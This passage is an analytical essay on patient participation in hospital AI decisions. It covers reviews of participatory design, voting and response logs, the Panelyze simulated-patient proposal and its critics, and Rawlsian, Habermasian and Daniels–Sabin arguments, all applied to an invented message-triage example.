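Recent reviews of health care show a similar pattern. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies that involved patients, carers or the public. Participants helped design the tool in 32 studies and introduce it in ten, but they did not help govern or monitor it afterwards in any of them. Only two of the 40 tools clearly used AI or similar methods, so the review mostly describes apps and telehealth. It would also miss a body like Stanford's patient panel, which reviews a hospital's tools without publishing a study of each one.

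Clinicians, or at least physicians, do somewhat better. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies that involved clinical staff. Physicians took part in nearly all of them and nurses in many, and in several projects staff influenced the choice or labelling of data. But the studies rarely discussed fairness or bias. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a review that found a comparable gap. The review screened 819 articles for value-sensitive design, a method for building the values of affected people into a technology, and found only nine that used it meaningfully. Most of the nine dealt with personal values such as trust, and hardly any with equity or institutional accountability.

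These reviews support the objection as a description of usual practice, but they do not show that participation has to be this way. Published papers also leave out much of what happens in a project. Rambach and colleagues sensibly recorded missing details as "not reported" rather than assuming nothing had happened.

### Pay, votes and a written record

Sloane and colleagues want organisers to treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, offering alternatives and paying people. Pay does not help much with some of the barriers that *Participation is the medicine for AI healthcare* lists, such as immigration status and fear of retaliation. It also does not give participants influence, since a hospital can pay its patients well and still ignore them.

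Voting gives patients influence only if they have enough votes to affect the result. Suppose a committee of 12 has four patients and eight professionals. Under simple majority rule, seven professionals can pass anything without a patient's support. If a proposal needs nine votes, the professionals must persuade at least one patient, and if it needs a separate majority of the patients, they must persuade three. A hospital that advertises "patients on the committee" should therefore say how many there are and what the voting rule is.

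Outsiders could more easily judge how much influence patients had if the hospital had a duty to respond to their suggestions and published a log of its responses. Most of the citizens' juries lacked such a duty, and Stanford does not appear to have published a log for its panel. If a hospital accepted all 30 suggestions about wording and colours but rejected all five about whether to buy a tool, its acceptance rate would be 86%, but the log would show that patients had no say in the important decisions. Sloane and colleagues suggest something similar for the whole field, a searchable database of design projects in which participation failed.

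Some researchers defend participation without any of these safeguards. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues of a two-hour session, "I would argue it's better than nothing", and there is evidence for this view. A few hours with social workers in San Francisco changed what a record-summarising tool looked for. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* mentions a project on severe mental illness that shifted towards explainable AI because of its public contributors. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), 84% of a self-selected panel considered it essential that people could request human review of an automated decision, and nobody considered it an accessory. The researchers do not present this as an estimate of public opinion, but it is still useful to a hospital that offers no way to request such a review.

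Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none. It can exploit people, strengthen those who already have power, or replace something better. Whether a short consultation does harm depends largely on what the organisers claim about it afterwards. A two-hour session with patients is useful if it helps find a confusing button, but the hospital should not then announce that patients support the tool.

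### Simulated patients

A cheaper option is to invite no patients at all and have a language model play them. Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, propose this for patient involvement in UK health research. They argue that the same available and articulate people dominate human panels while marginalised people stay away. Their system, Panelyze, works in five steps:

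1. It generates invented patients whose ages, ethnic groups and occupations match census figures to within 10 percent. Researchers can edit each one and its life story.
2. It extracts the aims and questions from a research proposal.
3. It writes a 3,000- to 5,000-word discussion among the invented patients, led by an invented involvement officer.
4. It produces materials such as plain-English summaries and quizzes for a human panel.
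5. Another model scores the proposal from 0 to 100 against the UK Standards for Public Involvement.

The published test used a proposal for a ten-year heart trial. The simulated panel warned that working people would lose wages by attending clinic visits and that "clopidogrel" was a less familiar name than "aspirin". Both points are sensible, but an experienced trial manager might also have made them. The proposal scored 79 and lost marks on governance because it had no advisory group of patients and the public, so the simulated panel in effect recommended involving real people.

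Steele and colleagues say that the system should supplement human panels rather than replace them, and that nobody has yet properly tested whether its personas represent real people. They have used it on about ten proposals but had permission to report only one. In early comparisons, the system and human panels agreed on key issues, and each raised topics that the other had missed. HTN (2025) reports that NHS Golden Jubilee, the Scottish hospital where one of the researchers works, said involvement coordinators had rated the simulated feedback as comparable to that of human panels. Coordinators can recognise useful feedback, but they cannot tell whether the patients who were not consulted would have agreed with it.

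### How closely models match people

Models do best at reproducing overall patterns. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3 received the backgrounds of real respondents to a US election survey and gave answers that correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94.

Patients' reactions are harder to simulate. In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same hospital documents and questions to 99 members of the public and to four models simulating people of different backgrounds. The models matched people better on factual questions than on how clear the document felt. On the factual questions, all four models' answers were closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people without one. The models also chose "I don't know" too rarely. A hospital that tested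 a leaflet this way might therefore miss confusion among the readers who most need a clearer one.

Simulated patients also resemble one another too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents on psychiatric questionnaires. Of two people with the same total score, one might sleep badly while the other feels worthless, but the models tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level. Real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' did. Even healthy students whom researchers had told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" about as often as injured students with the same scores, while no model did so even half as often.

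The study explains this with a limit from information theory. Simulated patients can differ only because their instructions differ or because the model answers partly at random. An instruction that names one of four levels of severity carries very little information:

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Panelyze's life stories contain far more detail, so its personas can differ more, but every difference comes from the census, the model or the researcher. In the psychiatric study, larger models and better prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Giving the model a real patient's symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews, but this requires asking a real patient about their symptoms first.

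Simulated patients also don't behave much like real ones when they use a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers replaced their human participants with models that queried another model for medical advice. The simulated patients chose the right kind of care more often than real people did, and their results only weakly predicted which cases real people would find difficult. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would probably overestimate its safety.

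Most of these models have since been replaced by better ones, and none of these studies tested a simulated involvement panel directly. But unusual answers matter more in a panel than average ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which models exaggerated majority views, a serious fault in a system meant to represent people the majority overlooks.

### What would be lost

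In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) reply to the Panelyze proposal. Three of them work in patient involvement and the fourth is a member of the public. They see no clear role for human public contributors in designing or evaluating the system, and they argue that even a perfectly accurate one would displace the people it claims to represent. Patients also gain confidence and contacts from taking part, and researchers learn things they had not thought to ask about, such as which words people find distressing in a neonatal intensive care unit.

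Their argument holds even though most of the group have an interest in the outcome, since the jobs of involvement professionals are also at stake. A real patient can refuse to endorse a project, or come back a year later and ask what happened to her suggestion. An invented patient does neither unless a researcher asks for it, so a simulated panel gives researchers the approval they would get from token participation without the risk that a participant will complain.

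If a question can be answered from experience, their checklist calls for asking at least one person who has that experience. This would rule out much of what Panelyze does, perhaps too much. Using a simulated panel to find jargon before a real meeting seems harmless, provided that nobody counts it as involvement in a grant application. Lammons and colleagues themselves support AI for translation and captions, and Wang and colleagues expect language models to create new ways for stakeholders to take part. A hospital that uses a language model to interpret for a Somali-speaking patient gives that patient some influence, which it would not do by using the same model to simulate one.

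### From "is" to "ought"

Even if a hospital avoids all these faults by paying a well-chosen panel, giving it a binding vote and publishing the result, the panel's decision might not be right.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Two surveys of doctors illustrate the problem. In a survey Donald Oken published in 1961, about 90% of physicians at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey Dennis Novack and colleagues published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. If agreement among doctors settled the matter, hiding the diagnosis would have been right in 1961 and wrong in 1979. It seems more likely that most of the earlier doctors were mistaken.

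Asking patients would have been an improvement, but it leaves the same gap in the argument:

- Most patients want to know their diagnosis.
- Therefore, doctors ought to tell them.

The conclusion follows only if we add a moral premise, such as "doctors ought to respect what patients want to know about their own bodies", which no survey can establish. This premise is better than "doctors ought to do whatever most patients want", which would require doctors to prescribe antibiotics for colds if most patients wanted them.

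Participation can still be useful despite this gap, because applying many moral principles requires facts about people. A hospital that wants to respect its patients' wishes, for example, has to find out what they are. But labelling and grouping participants' remarks, as in the maternal health study, shows only what people value, not that they are right to value it.

### A vote that leaves some patients worse off

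The problem is most serious when a majority accepts a tool that works worse for a minority. This is a realistic risk because *Examining inclusivity*, a review of 129 articles, found disparities in how AI performs for diverse and marginalised groups in health and social care.

Suppose that a hospital wants a language model to pick out urgent messages from patients. Nurses now recognise 80% of them, whoever writes them. The model would recognise 92% of those in fluent English but only 70% of those from patients who write limited English. Out of 1,000 urgent messages, 900 come from the larger group (all the figures are invented):

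| | Missed, fluent English | Missed, limited English | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Model | 72 | 30 | 102 |

A hypothetical panel of 20 patients approves the model by 18 votes to two, and the two who object write limited English. The vote would have exceeded the Australian jury's 80% threshold. Should the hospital use the model?

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described a method for testing moral opinions. People start with their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly, with enough information and without a personal stake in the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result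 reflective equilibrium. Because the method starts with moral judgements and tests them against one another, it does not derive an "ought" from an "is".

Opinions can be consistent with one another and still be prejudices. In "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979), Norman Daniels therefore also required the principles to fit background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what morality does in a society. These theories need independent support so that they don't just restate the judgements people began with.

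The 18 panel members presumably voted for the model because it would miss about half as many emergencies. But they might also accept the principle from the UK deliberation that no group should receive worse care because of AI. That principle conflicts with their vote, so they would have to revise one or the other. They could weaken the principle to "no group should receive worse care unless many more people benefit". They would then have to test the new version on other cases, such as dismissing the hospital's interpreters to pay for more beds. If they found that unacceptable, they would have a reason to doubt both the weaker principle and their vote. Daniels's own theory supports those doubts. In *Just Health Care* (1985), he argued that health care matters largely because it protects people's fair share of opportunities, and patients who struggle with the hospital's language already have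 fewer opportunities.

Reflective equilibrium would therefore probably lead the panel to refuse the model until it worked better for the minority, but it does not guarantee this. A member who consistently cares only about the total number of missed emergencies could dismiss the interpreters too and still hold coherent views. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs coherent adds little if they had no credibility to begin with. Daniels thought that background theories could help, but careful people can disagree about those too.

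One philosopher could apply the method without a panel, using participants only as a source of judgements. But she might easily overlook patients who write limited English if she had never met any.

### Discourse ethics

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that nobody could do this work alone. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he argued that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in a practical discussion. They must all be able to accept the foreseeable consequences of following it and prefer them to those of the known alternatives. Under the rules of the discussion, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any claim and express their wishes and needs, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them.

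Discourse ethics demands much more than a vote. A vote of 18 to 2 shows only that 18 people were satisfied. The two objectors have a good reason to refuse, because the model would miss 50% more emergencies in their group. Discourse ethics requires the others to answer them. An invented patient could not stand in for the objectors, because Habermas insisted on actual argument between real people.

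Continuing the discussion might produce a better plan. One of the objectors could suggest that the model read the messages in fluent English and nurses read the rest:

72 + 20 = 92 missed messages

This option is better than using the model alone, both for the minority and overall, and it leaves the majority no worse off. If the organisers had let the panel answer only "yes" or "no", it might never have been mentioned. Delgado and colleagues' finding that participants seldom shape a system's purpose therefore matters for whether a decision is right, as well as for who has power.

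But suppose the hospital cannot reliably separate the two kinds of message. If it keeps relying on nurses, it will miss 108 urgent messages from fluent writers that the model would have caught. Someone in that majority could reasonably reject the current arrangement, just as the objectors reject the new one. If neither side can persuade the other, neither option has the agreement of everyone that discourse ethics requires, but the hospital still has to choose one by Monday. Habermas accepted that people whose interests conflict may have to settle for a fair compromise, which is a lower standard than agreement.

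His conditions are also hard to meet in a hospital. Patients in intensive care cannot join the discussion, and patients with limited English may need an interpreter to follow it. Someone can argue on their behalf, but the quality of the decision then depends on how well that person understands them.

### Legitimate but possibly wrong

A more modest view is that participation can make a decision legitimate without making it correct. A decision is legitimate if the hospital has the right to make it and people have reason to accept it for now, even if they disagree with it. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls noted that a criminal trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. In his 1995 "Reply to Habermas", he argued that laws, likewise, can be legitimate and still unjust.

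Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an account of this kind in "Limits to Health Care" (1997), which concerned insurers that refuse to pay for treatments. Reasonable people disagree about the principles for such decisions, so Daniels and Sabin asked what would make the process fair. The decision-maker must publish its reasons, and these must be reasons that people who want to cooperate on fair terms would consider relevant. There must also be a way to appeal and revise the decision, and someone must enforce these conditions.

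By this standard, the hospital could adopt the model after the vote only if it also published the results for both groups and explained why it could not have nurses read the minority's messages. Saying that the software was cheaper would probably not be enough, but it might be enough to say that the model will catch 98 more emergencies a year and that the hospital has no reliable way to separate the messages. A patient who writes limited English could appeal, perhaps by asking the hospital to mark her record so that a nurse always reads her messages.

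This account fits what panels and juries can realistically do, but it doesn't help their members decide how to vote. A juror who wonders whether to accept ten more missed emergencies in one group in exchange for 108 fewer in another learns only that either outcome will be legitimate. The account is also weakest for people who lose every vote. Patients who write limited English might be outvoted on the scribe, the chatbot and the appointment system, and a fair procedure gives them little reason to accept a hospital that gets steadily worse for them. Some protections therefore have to be exempt from voting, and the panel cannot decide which ones by a vote.

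The requirement to revise decisions is probably the most useful part in practice. Before introducing the model, the hospital could decide how many missed messages in the smaller group would lead it to withdraw the model. It would have to count that group separately, because a fall in the total from 200 missed messages to 102 would look like a success.
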